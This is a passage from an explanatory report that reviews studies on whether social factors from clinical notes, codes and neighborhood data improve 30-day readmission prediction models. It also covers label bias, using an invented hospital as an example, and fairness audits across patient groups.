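| Only the version without social inputs flags them | 150 | 30 |
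| Only the version with social inputs flags them | 150 | 42 |

Adding the social inputs leads the model to flag 42 readmitted patients it had missed and drop 30 it had flagged, for a net gain of 12. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so the hospital would need more than one year of data to trust it.

Some published gains come from comparisons that changed more than the inputs. *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk* (Zhang, 2026) reports that AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.79 after neighborhood data were added. But the paper also compares six algorithms, apparently all using the neighborhood data, and there 0.68 is the AUROC of logistic regression and 0.79 is that of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The rise may therefore come from the algorithm. The stated exclusions also leave 4,018 hospitalizations, 1,000 more than the 3,018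 patients in the analysis, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The Maryland study by Belouali and colleagues has a similar problem with calibration. The Brier score fell from 0.22 to 0.09 when they added coded social factors to LACE's inputs. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. However, giving every patient the average risk of 11.2% would score about 0.10, which is much better than the LACE model's 0.22. Tuning could give readmitted patients extra weight in training, which inflates every predicted risk. It probably did so only for the LACE model, in which case the social factors had little to do with the improvement.

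### Heart-attack patients at Vanderbilt and Dartmouth

Brown, Ricket and colleagues (2022), in *Information Extraction From Electronic Health Records to Predict Readmission*, came closest to a fair test with clinical notes. They trained models on 6,165 patients discharged from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee after a heart attack between 2007 and 2016, then applied the models to 4,024 similar patients at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire. Within 30 days, 15.1% of the Vanderbilt patients and 10.2% of the Dartmouth patients were readmitted to a hospital.

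The rule-based tool Moonstone searched the notes for seven factors: living alone, practical help, failure to take medication, trouble with daily activities, a medical condition that causes such trouble, dementia and depression. Several of these are health problems, and none concerns housing, transportation or money, so the study is a limited test of social circumstances as predictors.

Moonstone also recorded whether each mention was positive, negative or uncertain, and for each topic the team kept the version most strongly related to readmission. For living alone, this was an uncertain mention. For practical help, it was any mention, whether the patient had help or lacked it. Inputs like these partly measure whether staff discussed the topic.

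Brown and colleagues tested three regressions that shrink weak coefficients (elastic net, LASSO and ridge) and two models that combine many decision trees (random forest and gradient boosting). The table gives their AUROCs with default settings.

| Model | Vanderbilt, clinical data | Vanderbilt, with note factors | Dartmouth, clinical data | Dartmouth, with note factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.683 | 0.696 | 0.603 | 0.609 |
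| Gradient boosting | 0.705 | 0.691 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Elastic net | 0.695 | 0.699 | 0.527 | 0.520 |
| Ridge | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.541 | 0.518 |
| LASSO | 0.695 | 0.699 | 0.528 | 0.520 |

The team also ran each model with tuned settings. Adding the note factors raised AUROC in eight of the ten Vanderbilt comparisons and lowered it in two. No change exceeded 0.019, and none was statistically significant. The best model without the note factors had an AUROC of 0.705, and the best with them had 0.704. Models using only the note factors had AUROCs between 0.519 and 0.629.

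Every model did worse at Dartmouth, partly because Dartmouth's records lacked some of the clinical inputs. The factors drawn from notes also meant something different there. Moonstone found 232,034 mentions at Dartmouth and 46,123 at Vanderbilt, although Dartmouth had a third fewer patients in the study. Notes mentioned practical help for 85% of Dartmouth patients and 35% of Vanderbilt patients, and taking medication for 60% and 5%. A weight learned where a mention is unusual makes little sense where most patients have one. Brown and colleagues kept the Vanderbilt weights, so they tested whether a finished model transfers. Refitting on Dartmouth patients might have given a better result.

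The other two measures were even less informative. The best Vanderbilt model without note factors gave well-calibrated risks for 32% of predictions, and the best one with them did so for 39%, but one used LASSO and the other gradient boosting. At Dartmouth the best figures were 17% without the factors and under 1% with them. The team flagged only patients with a predicted risk above 50%, which hardly any patient has. The best Vanderbilt models flagged 2.1% of readmitted patients without the factors and 2.6% with them, a difference of about one person in the test set.

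The result that Brown and colleagues call "null" does not rule out a modest gain. They calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC gain of 0.04, but the published intervals are wider than that calculation implies. For the tuned ridge model, the interval runs from a loss of 0.060 to a gain of 0.082. Even by their calculation, reliably detecting a gain of 0.01 would require 16 times as many test patients, or about 20,000. A hospital with fewer patients can use cross-validation, which trains the model several times and holds out a different group of patients each time, so that every patient is used for testing once.

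*Augmenting the Hospital Score with social risk factors to improve prediction* (Ricket, Matheny and colleagues, 2024) used the same Vanderbilt patients and the same seven factors but started from the HOSPITAL score. Comparing the two studies shows how the gain in prediction varied with the starting model.

| Starting model | AUROC without note factors | AUROC with them | 95% interval for the gain |
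|---|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL total | 0.635 | 0.669 | 0.005 to 0.062 |
| HOSPITAL inputs, entered separately | 0.651 | 0.672 | −0.006 to 0.048 |
| Full clinical data, LASSO | 0.695 | 0.699 | −0.094 to 0.102 |

Only the gain over the HOSPITAL total was statistically significant. The total loses information, since a five-day stay and a thirty-day stay both earn 2 points, and the note factors may have recovered some of it. The HOSPITAL score was also unusually weak here. Every patient had the procedure point, so the team dropped that input, and the record listed only 1.2% of admissions as urgent or emergency, which is hard to believe for heart attacks. The intervals overlap, so the pattern across the three rows is only suggestive. Still, a hospital should test social inputs against the best clinical model it can run, because a weak score is easier to beat.

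Both studies also used notes dated up to 30 days after discharge, so information from the readmission may have leaked into the inputs. The teams grouped mentions by hospital encounter, which may have excluded the later notes, but the published methods leave this unclear. If late notes were included, they probably made the social factors look more predictive. This possibility makes the gain over the total HOSPITAL score less convincing, and the lack of a clear gain over full clinical data more convincing.

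### Tests with chart review, codes and addresses

Other studies are hard to summarize, and researchers disagree even about what earlier studies found. Brown and colleagues cite Navathe and colleagues as improving prediction with factors from notes. Ricket and colleagues, largely the same team as Brown's, cite the same study as finding no improvement.

Wray, Vali and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the association of social risk with heart failure readmission*, avoided extraction errors by having people read the charts. They drew a random sample of 1,500 veterans aged 65 or over whom the Veterans Health Administration (VA) had hospitalized for heart failure in 2012. Pairs of reviewers looked for living alone, lack of social support and marginal housing in the year before the admission, which excluded notes written after discharge. The study identified substance abuse from codes and low income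 from VA co-payment records. Medicare's readmission model, with age and 32 clinical variables, had an AUROC of 0.62, and adding the five social factors left it at 0.62. A model with only age and the social factors had an AUROC of 0.52.

The results for individual social factors rest on very few patients. Reviewers found a lack of social support in 12 of the 1,500 patients, six of whom returned, and the adjusted odds ratio was 4.65, with an interval from 1.31 to 17.38. Marginal housing seemed to protect patients, with an odds ratio of 0.21. Wray and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, that the VA tends to discharge homeless veterans to care facilities. But only 23 patients had marginal housing, and two of them returned, compared with about five expected at the average rate. At that rate, two or fewer would return by chance about one time in nine.

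A larger VA study, *Using social risks to predict unplanned hospital readmission and emergency care* (Cornell, Hua and colleagues, 2024), found a strong association between social risks and readmission but did not test whether adding them improved a prediction model. It grouped diagnosis codes, screening answers, social workers' assessments, clinic visit types and addresses into nine kinds of social risk, and combined eight of them into a score. It did not use the text of notes. The abstract gives 156,690 admissions, but the results cover 51,832. Of the veterans in the top 5% on the social risk score, 15.3% were readmitted, compared with 6.9% of those in the top 5% on the VA's existing risk score, the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score.

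The existing score is a weak baseline here, because the average readmission rate was 7.4%, so picking veterans at random would also have beaten it. CAN predicts hospitalization or death over a year, and perhaps many of its highest-scoring veterans died or entered a care facility. Cornell and colleagues also had the HOSPITAL score for these veterans, but they did not report its AUROC with and without the social risks. They say their main aim was to help clinicians find veterans who need social care, not to improve marginally on a full clinical model.

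The Maryland study, by Belouali and colleagues, has the most patients. A model using LACE's inputs had an AUROC of 0.698. Adding social codes raised it to 0.702, adding county statistics raised it to 0.705, and adding both (the full model) raised it to 0.708. With 158,000 test patients, even these small differences were statistically significant. Each model had its own cutoff, and the full model found fewer readmitted patients than LACE (62.5% against 72.9%) because it flagged far fewer people. At the full model's false positive rate, LACE would have found roughly 61%, so the full model finds between one and two more patients for every 100 readmissions.

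In New York, Zhang and colleagues added patients' demographics, insurance and neighborhood statistics to a simplified HOSPITAL score for 19,941 admissions. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.67, which was not a significant change, although it rose more in some subgroups. They also report a net reclassification improvement of 14.6% for patients who were readmitted or died. This means the predicted risk rose for about 57 of every 100 of these patients and fell for the other 43. A rise from 15.0% to 15.1% counts the same as a rise from 15% to 40%, so we can't tell from this figure how many patients the hospital would newly flag.

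The other neighborhood studies, by contrast, found no improvement. Obuobi and colleagues found that adding census-tract statistics to the HOSPITAL score in Chicago lowered its AUROC from 0.735 to 0.713. Extra inputs seldom make a regression that much worse on the same patients, so the two figures may not cover the same admissions. The published score groups include only 31,235 of the 37,105 admissions. *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery* also found that census-tract measures did not improve prediction of readmission within 90 days, although they contributed to the model's predictions. An input can contribute a lot by replacing another that would have done as well, so testing whether it improves prediction requires running the model without it, not just ranking the inputs by importance.

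Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Integrating Social Determinant of Health Data*, found a clearer gain. The AUROC of their logistic regression for 39,066 heart-failure patients rose from 0.617 with 36 clinical variables to 0.645 when they added 159 variables on neighborhoods and buildings. The language models sorted public neighborhood variables into five categories, such as education, and did not read patients' notes. The team tested how well this sorting matched human labels, but the readmission models used the human labels, even though the abstract describes the best set of variables as "LLM-annotated". The starting model was also weak, since its clinical data seem to have included little about earlier admissions.

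| Study | Social inputs | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wray and colleagues | Chart review, codes, income | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Belouali and colleagues | Codes, county statistics | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Demographics, insurance, census tract | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Obuobi and colleagues | Census tract | 0.735 | 0.713 |
| Fensore and colleagues | Census tract | 0.617 | 0.645 |

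### Why the gains are small

Many social factors are rare, and a rare factor cannot change AUROC much. Suppose 2% of patients have a factor that doubles the odds of readmission, and 15% of patients without it are readmitted. The odds for patients without the factor are 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.176. Doubling them gives 0.353 for patients with the factor, a probability of 26%.

| | Patients | Readmitted | Not readmitted |
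|---|---|---|---|
| With the factor | 200 | 52 | 148 |
| Without the factor | 9,800 | 1,470 | 8,330 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,522 | 8,478 |

The factor is present in 3.4% of readmitted patients and 1.7% of the others. Now take one patient from each group, as AUROC does. Usually neither has the factor, and the pair is a tie, which counts as half. For a single yes/no input, the calculation simplifies to:

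AUROC = 0.5 + (share of readmitted patients with the factor − share of other patients with it) / 2

The result is 0.5 + (0.034 − 0.017) / 2, or about 0.508, barely better than guessing. If all 200 patients with the factor were readmitted, the result would be only 0.56. A factor that doubled the odds and affected 30% of patients would reach 0.58.

Adding the 2% factor to a clinical model would raise its AUROC from 0.70 to about 0.702 if the factor is unrelated to the other inputs. A gain of 0.01 would take five or six such factors, all unrelated to one another. Factors in real data can be weaker. Used alone, the homelessness code in Maryland has an AUROC of 0.5003, and lack of social support in Wray and colleagues' study has an AUROC of 0.507 despite its large odds ratio.

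Social factors also overlap with the clinical inputs. A patient with no way to reach a clinic last year may have gone to the emergency department several times, and both LACE and HOSPITAL count earlier visits or admissions. In the study by Cornell and colleagues, veterans with a recorded social risk had an average HOSPITAL score of 4.67, against 3.84 for the others. Veterans short of food had a readmission rate of 12.9%, compared with 5.2% for those with no recorded social risk. Their rate fell to 9.1% after adjustment for age, sex, the HOSPITAL score and the other social risks, which removed about half of the gap.

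Brown and colleagues looked for overlap with the variance inflation factor, which measures how well the other inputs predict a given input. The factor exceeded 10 for 39 variables, meaning that the other inputs explained more than 90% of the variation in each. However, the team had created many inputs by multiplying a note factor by a clinical variable, and such products overlap with the variables used to make them. Obuobi and colleagues argue that the HOSPITAL score already reflects social disadvantage, but their neighborhood measures explained only 0.2% of the variation in the score, which suggests almost no overlap. A likelier explanation is that census tract data provide little information about a particular patient, especially when 63% of the patients lived in areas of extreme poverty.

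Poor recording of social factors lowers the gains further. Wray and colleagues found a lack of social support in under 1% of their veterans, although 19% lived alone, and they think the true rate of lacking support was much higher. Moonstone missed about a quarter of the relevant mentions, and both Vanderbilt studies counted a factor as absent when Moonstone did not find it. Better extraction should help, but none of these tests used a current language model to read the notes.

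In the invented hospital, unstable housing as extracted from notes and checked by staff has an AUROC of 0.509 by itself. If the hospital knew every patient's true housing status, the AUROC would be 0.519. Perfect information about one uncommon circumstance will not make a mediocre risk model good, though full knowledge of several factors might improve it noticeably.

Some health systems already act on these problems. The VA subsidizes transportation, phones patients after discharge and provides home support to those who qualify, which may be why living alone and low income made no difference among its heart-failure patients. The same factors could matter more at a hospital that offers none of these services.

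### What a small gain can mean for the patients affected

AUROC averages over all pairs of patients, so a large change in the predictions for a few of them barely affects it. In the 2% example, a model without the factor would predict about 30 readmissions among the 200 affected patients, if their other inputs were typical, but 52 would occur. Adding the factor corrects each affected patient's predicted risk from about 15% to 26%, while AUROC hardly changes.

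Each point on the LACE scale multiplies the odds of readmission by about 1.21, so doubling the odds is equivalent to adding between three and four points. If the odds doubled for a patient with 7 points, which is below the usual cutoff of 10, that patient would have the same risk as one with 10 or 11. Mr. R., with 13 points, would see his risk rise from about 20% to 33% if his lack of transportation doubled his odds.

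A hospital can check for this directly by comparing each version's predicted readmissions with the number that occurred among test patients who have the factor. If 200 test patients have it, and the version without social inputs predicts 30 readmissions when 52 occur, the difference is far larger than chance would produce. The comparison would mean little in a group as small as the 12 patients without social support in Wray and colleagues' study.

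## What readmission leaves out as a measure of need

All the tests in the last section compared predictions with recorded readmissions. A hospital that sends out nurses and arranges rides wants to know who will get sick again and need help, which is slightly different. A model can predict recorded readmissions well and still rank patients badly by need, because a hospital can record a return only if the patient is able to get there.

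Suppose Mr. R.'s heart failure gets worse on day 12. He has no car and there is no bus, so he may stay home and hope it passes. A neighbor may drive him to a closer hospital that doesn't share its records, or he may die at home. In each case, the hospital that discharged him would have the same data as if he had recovered.

Other patients come back because they have nowhere else to get care. A woman with no regular doctor may go to the emergency department for a wound check, and if the doctor on duty admits her as a precaution, her record will look like that of someone whose illness flared up. She needs help, but a clinic appointment would do more for her than a home nurse.

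Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, argued that four readmission models, including LACE and HOSPITAL, may underestimate risk for the people who face the most barriers to care, because hospital use depends on insurance, access, willingness to seek care and the resources of local hospitals. They relied on published research and did not run the models on patients, so they could not measure the size of the effect.

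This problem is called label bias. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines label bias as systematic error in the label as a measure of the outcome people care about. Random error does much less harm because it does not push predictions up or down for any particular kind of patient.

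### A program that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial program that helped a health system choose patients for extra care, such as closer attention to their chronic illnesses. Industry estimates cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* suggest that health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

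The program's developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the next year. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide by some of the same researchers, explains that costs reflect illness, since sick people need expensive care, but also reflect unequal spending. American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients are more often underinsured or lack a reliable way to reach a hospital, and partly because doctors recommend less care for them. The program accurately predicted these lower costs even though it did not use race as an input.

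The team had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the program would have passed a routine calibration check. But Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Among patients whom the program rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses. Laboratory results and blood pressure mostly showed the same pattern.

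To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to NIHCM, a health research foundation. The share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, HealthExec reported. Black patients made up only 12.3% of the whole sample, so they were already overrepresented in the original program, and a hospital that compared only their share of those selected with their share of its population would have found nothing wrong.

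The swap shows how far the program was from treating equally sick patients alike, but a hospital can't run a program that way. It can retrain the model on a better label, as the team also did. The team's Brookings article, *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, reports that this nearly doubled the number of Black patients selected. A label that combined health and cost removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score.

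These corrections measure need by the number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so this count may still miss illness in people with poor access to care. The sickest patients also may not be the ones who gain the most from extra care.

### How readmission differs from cost

Readmission, like cost, measures care that patients received. Someone who can't get to a hospital has neither a bill nor a readmission, so a model can be well calibrated on either label and still underestimate that person's need.

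The direction of the error is harder to predict for readmission than for cost. Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, but Black, Hispanic and poorer patients have higher than average readmission rates, as Wang, Landers and colleagues note. One reason may be that people with little access to routine care end up in the hospital with complications. Scientific American describes this pattern in the cost study, where spending on Black patients went more often to emergency visits for diabetes or high blood pressure. Total cost includes routine care, which these patients missed, while readmission counts mostly the emergencies that followed.

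*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, which covers Maryland and Florida, found that the models wrongly flagged Black and low-income patients more often than others. A flag counted as wrong if the data showed no readmission, but some of those patients may have been ill at home. The evidence of label bias is therefore much weaker for readmission than for cost. It is strongest for circumstances that keep people away from hospitals, such as a lack of transportation.

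### When no car looks like good health

Suppose 500 of the invented hospital's 10,000 patients lack transportation. The table shows how many patients became ill enough within 30 days to need hospital care and what happened to them.

| Invented hospital | Lack transportation (500) | All others (9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to this hospital | 60 (12.0%) | 1,492 (15.7%) |
| Went to another hospital | 40 | 285 |
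| Died without reaching a hospital | 8 | 38 |
| Stayed home, ill and untreated | 22 | 85 |
| All who needed hospital care | 130 (26.0%) | 1,900 (20.0%) |

Patients without transportation needed hospital care more often but returned to this hospital less often. A logistic regression on the hospital's own records would give lack of transportation an odds ratio of 0.73. If the hospital added this odds ratio to LACE, Mr. R.'s predicted risk would fall from about 20% to 15% because he has no car. Using the odds ratio for needing care, 1.41, would instead raise it to about 26%.

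Better extraction would make this worse, because the model would lower the scores of more patients like him. Testing on new patients would not reveal the mistake. Only 12% of these patients return, as the model predicts, so its calibration for them is good, and the transportation input slightly improves AUROC.

Cornell and colleagues left "access to care", one of their nine kinds of social risk, out of their score for veterans. The category covered transportation problems and needs such as help with insurance or lodging near an appointment, and it was recorded for 5.3% of discharges. In their first models, it appeared to lower the chance of readmission, an emergency visit or both. They dropped it because including it would have given lower priority to veterans who can't reach a hospital, and they accepted that the score might predict slightly worse without it.

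The negative association may also exist because the VA's travel subsidies and social workers had already solved many of these veterans' transportation problems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar case in a model of pneumonia deaths. Patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them aggressively, so the model rated asthma as protective. If rides keep these veterans well, a hospital that stopped arranging them because of the low scores would remove the reason the scores were low. Cornell and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which lack of transportation increased emergency visits, so each hospital has to check the direction of the association in its own data.

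Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that a model will predict the true outcome better without such an input if, among patients who are alike on the model's other inputs, the input is related to the label and the true outcome in opposite directions, or is unrelated to the true outcome. They prove this for average squared error when the input adds a fixed amount to the prediction. In the table, a model with no inputs would give everyone a risk of 15.5%. That is still too low for the 500 patients without transportation, but it is closer to their true rate of 26% than the 12% they get when the model includes the input.

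A hospital can directly measure how a social circumstance relates to readmission, but it usually has to reason about how that circumstance relates to need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example concerns arrests. If two people have equally long arrest records and one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because the police there catch a larger share of them. Similarly, if two patients have the same number of hospital admissions in the past year and one has no transportation, that patient has probably been sicker, because it took more severe illness to get him to the hospital. This reasoning applies to any model built on LACE or HOSPITAL.

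They also tested the idea on the synthetic data released with the 2019 cost study, which imitate the original data. One model predicted cost from 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 inputs about current health. For every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues advise hospitals to concentrate on the label because a biased label will produce a biased model whatever the inputs are. The smaller model was probably still biased, but the choice of inputs matters when a hospital can't change the label.

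This remedy works only when the model uses social factors extracted from the notes, because a model that takes the whole note as input can still learn that "no car" is associated with fewer readmissions.

### Other outcomes to predict

Changing the label deals with the problem more directly. In the invented hospital's figures, each broader label brings the estimate for transportation closer to the true value.

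| Label | Lack transportation | All others | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to this hospital | 12.0% | 15.7% | 0.73 |
| Return to any hospital | 20.0% | 18.7% | 1.09 |
| Return to any hospital, or death | 21.6% | 19.1% | 1.17 |
| Any need for hospital care | 26.0% | 20.0% | 1.41 |

Linking records across hospitals is enough to reverse the misleading association here. The VA can do some of this because it pays for veterans' care at community hospitals, and Cornell and colleagues counted those stays. Wang, Landers and colleagues describe joining such data as often impractical, if not impossible, for most hospitals. An insurer's claims include stays at other hospitals, but only for its own members, and they arrive late. Matching records by name and address may also fail most often for people who move a lot, including those with unstable housing.

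Counting deaths along with readmissions, as the LACE index does, includes patients who died without returning to a hospital. A hospital needs outside death records to find people who died at home. Some of those deaths are expected, so a model trained on this combined outcome will also flag patients who chose to die at home and would not benefit from help meant to prevent a readmission.

Emergency visits are more common than readmissions, so they give a model more examples to learn from. In the VA data, 23.9% of discharges led to an emergency visit, more than three times the share that led to an unplanned readmission. But visits depend on access at least as much as readmissions do. After adjustment, veterans with access problems were less likely than other veterans to make an emergency visit, so adding visits to the label could strengthen the false impression that these patients are safe.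 Counting emergency visits for routine care would also raise the scores of people who have no regular doctor, which may be useful if the hospital can offer them a clinic. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* uses such a label for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

Predicting only preventable readmissions would focus the model on patients whom the hospital can help. If 30% of readmissions are preventable, the invented hospital would have about 470 a year to learn from instead of 1,552. Someone also has to decide which readmissions were preventable. If Mr. R. couldn't get to the pharmacy, felt dizzy and broke his hip, the algorithm that Donzé and colleagues used would probably not count his return as preventable, because his hip had nothing to do with the first stay. The label would still leave out the 70 patients without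 transportation who needed care and never came back to this hospital.

The most direct label is unmet need. A hospital could phone patients 30 days after discharge and ask whether they had needed care and gone without it, and why. This would be expensive, because callers would have to reach all 500 patients without transportation and about 2,200 others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 26% and 20% in the invented hospital. Patients who have lost their home or phone service would be the hardest to reach, so the answers would understate need where it is greatest.

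Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for some patients even if there are too few to train a model, because the sample can show which inputs to include. A hospital can also build a better label from data it already has. When Obermeyer and colleagues studied emergency triage at an academic medical center, they asked physicians and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the record. For discharged patients, the list might include unfilled prescriptions and missed follow-up visits, but the hospital would need to record the reason for each, since one patient may skip a visit because he feels well and another because he has no ride.

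### The case for keeping readmission

Readmission is easier to measure than any of the alternatives. A hospital knows within 30 days whether a patient has come back to it, at no extra cost and without asking the patient anything. Outsiders can check the figure, since Medicare calculates readmission rates from the claims that hospitals submit. Wang, Landers and colleagues note that unplanned readmission has several definitions, and some hospitals simply count any admission that began in the emergency department. But it would be much harder to agree on a definition of unmet need.

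Medicare's penalties depend on readmissions, so a hospital can justify paying for nurses and rides by pointing to the readmissions they prevent. A program that helps people who would otherwise have suffered at home may do more good but save the hospital nothing. Readmissions could even rise if patients who used to stay away now get a ride back.

Whether readmission is a biased label also depends on how the hospital uses the score. If it only wants to forecast its penalties, a return to any hospital is close to the ideal label, and the main defect is missing data on readmissions elsewhere. The bias becomes a problem when the hospital uses the same score to decide who needs help. A reasonable compromise is to keep predicting readmission, leave out any hardship that appears to lower the risk, and phone a sample of low-scoring patients each year, including as many as possible of those without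 transportation, to find out whether they were well or needed care and didn't return.

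## Comparing the model's errors between groups of patients

A model that predicts readmission slightly better on average can still miss more patients in one group than in another. To check for this, a hospital has to calculate the model's errors for each group with and without the social factors. According to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, no outside validation of LACE, HOSPITAL or two other readmission models had compared performance between Black and White patients or between richer and poorer ones by 2022.

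### Running the audit

The hospital should choose the groups before it looks at any results. Comparing twenty pairs of groups at the usual 5% significance level will produce about one difference by chance, and it is easy to think of a reason for it afterward. The usual groups are based on race and ethnicity, first language, insurance, age and sex. If the model includes a social factor such as unstable housing, the hospital should also treat patients with that problem as a group and divide them by race or language, because a model can do well for a racial or language group as a whole and still miss most readmissions among its unstably housed patients.

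Both versions' errors should be compared at the cutoff the hospital will use, so that each version flags the 1,500 patients the hospital can help. Equal error rates at another cutoff can be worthless. In a Florida study, *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction*, Gou, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted hospitalization within a year for 17,857 adults, mostly from social inputs such as housing, food and marital status. The version with the highest AUROC, which they call the most balanced, had a false negative rate of 99.8% for both Black and White patients, so it missed almost everyone who was hospitalized. A version trained on equal numbers of hospitalized and other patients had less equal error rates but was far more useful, missing 38% of Black, 39% of White and 54% of Hispanic patients who were hospitalized.

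The hospital should next calculate the false negative rate, false positive rate and calibration of each version of the model for each group of patients. It should check calibration across each whole group and again among patients near the cutoff, where a small error can change who gets help.

Many studies report only a ratio, one group's false negative rate divided by another's, and call anything from 0.80 to 1.25 fair. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Developing A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score (iPsRS)*, use this range but acknowledge that no cutoff is universally accepted. The result also depends on which rates are compared. False negative rates of 10% and 14% have a ratio of 1.4, which is outside the range, but the shares of readmitted patients the model correctly identifies, 90% and 86%, have a ratio of 0.96, which is within it. Reporting each group's rates avoids this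 problem.

Every rate needs a confidence interval. In the invented hospital, 1,232 patients in group A and 320 in group B return within 30 days. If a model misses 60% of the returning patients in each group, the 95% interval is about 3 percentage points either way for A and 5 for B. For a group with only 20 returning patients, 12 of them missed, the interval runs from 39% to 78%. That is too wide to tell whether the model works for them, so the hospital should pool several years of data and print the counts beside the percentages.

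A study can use a bootstrap to compare the model with and without the social factors. It draws patients at random from the test set a thousand times, allowing repeats. Each time, it recalculates both versions' error rates in each group and how much the gap between groups changes when the social factors are added. The middle 95% of these changes gives the confidence interval for the social factors' effect on the gap. The study should draw patients rather than hospital stays, because stays by the same patient are not independent.

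### Why the measures conflict

A hospital might want flags to be equally reliable in both groups, and also want equal false negative and false positive rates. If the groups have different readmission rates, no imperfect model can do all three. Chouldechova (2017) showed this in a paper on predicting which offenders will reoffend, and the same arithmetic applies to patients:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

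Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its patients who are readmitted. PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged patients who are readmitted. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have base rates of 12% and 20%, and the model has a PPV of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

| | Base rate 12% | Base rate 20% |
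|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | 120 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 72 | 120 |
| All flagged, if 30% of them are readmitted | 240 | 400 |
| Flagged but not readmitted | 168 | 280 |
| Not readmitted | 880 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 19% | 35% |

The model is equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of returning patients in each, but its false positive rate is nearly twice as high in the second group. If the hospital lowered that group's rate to 19% while still finding 60% of its returning patients, flags would no longer be equally reliable, because 44% of flagged patients in the second group would return, compared with 30% in the first.

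The hospital therefore has to decide which error matters most. When a flag leads to an offer of help, missing a patient who needed it is usually worse than phoning one who did not, which is a reason to look at the false negative rate first and use calibration as a check.

The conflict grows with the difference between the groups' base rates. In the invented hospital the base rates are 15.4% and 16.0%, and the same PPV and FNR would give false positive rates of 25% and 27%. A ten-point gap in false positive rates there would need an explanation other than base rates.

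### Errors by race in Maryland and Florida

The largest audit of readmission models is *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, which used 10.6 million discharges from 2016 to 2019. It tested the HOSPITAL score without its two laboratory values, LACE, and CMS's readmission model, once with its published weights and once retrained on local data. None of the models used social factors from notes, so the results show the gaps between patient groups before a hospital adds those factors.

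| Model | State | FNR, White | FNR, Black | FPR, White | FPR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | Maryland | 72% | 63% | 11% | 16% |
| LACE | Florida | 71% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
| HOSPITAL, modified | Maryland | 75% | 69% | 10% | 12% |
| HOSPITAL, modified | Florida | 71% | 59% | 12% | 14% |
| CMS, published weights | Maryland | 34% | 24% | 43% | 54% |
| CMS, published weights | Florida | 47% | 28% | 34% | 47% |
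| CMS, retrained | Maryland | 31% | 26% | 31% | 35% |
| CMS, retrained | Florida | 41% | 28% | 30% | 38% |

In every row the model missed a larger share of White patients and wrongly flagged a larger share of Black patients. It also missed a smaller share of low-income patients than of others and wrongly flagged a larger share. Both gaps between Black and White patients arise because a larger share of Black patients score above the cutoff. In Maryland, LACE flagged 18.6% of Black and 12.9% of White patients. The published rates imply that about 25% of the flagged Black patients and 24% of the flagged White patients were readmitted. A LACE flag was about equally reliable for the two groups, but the error rates were clearly unequal, which is a real example of the conflict described above.

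*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* warns against responding to these figures by raising the cutoff for Black patients to reduce false positives. Black and low-income patients had more chronic illness and longer stays, so some of their false positives may reflect unmet need. The paper also suggests that White and richer patients may return for less serious reasons, which a model of illness would miss. The data don't include a measure of need, so they can't confirm either explanation.

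The gaps varied widely between hospitals, so a hospital can't assume that the statewide figures apply to it. They shrank as the share of Black patients rose, and in Florida hospitals where most patients were Black, they reversed for LACE and HOSPITAL. In Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, both groups had above-average readmission rates, so smaller gaps were not a sign of better care.

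The study is much weaker on calibration. It reports better Brier scores for White patients, but those scores are almost identical to the overall error rates in its other tables, so the team probably computed them from yes/no flags instead of probabilities. It also describes p-values below 0.001 on the Hosmer-Lemeshow test as excellent fit, although a low p-value on that test indicates poor fit. With millions of discharges, even a trivial misfit would produce a p-value that low.

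### Adding social data and comparing the groups again

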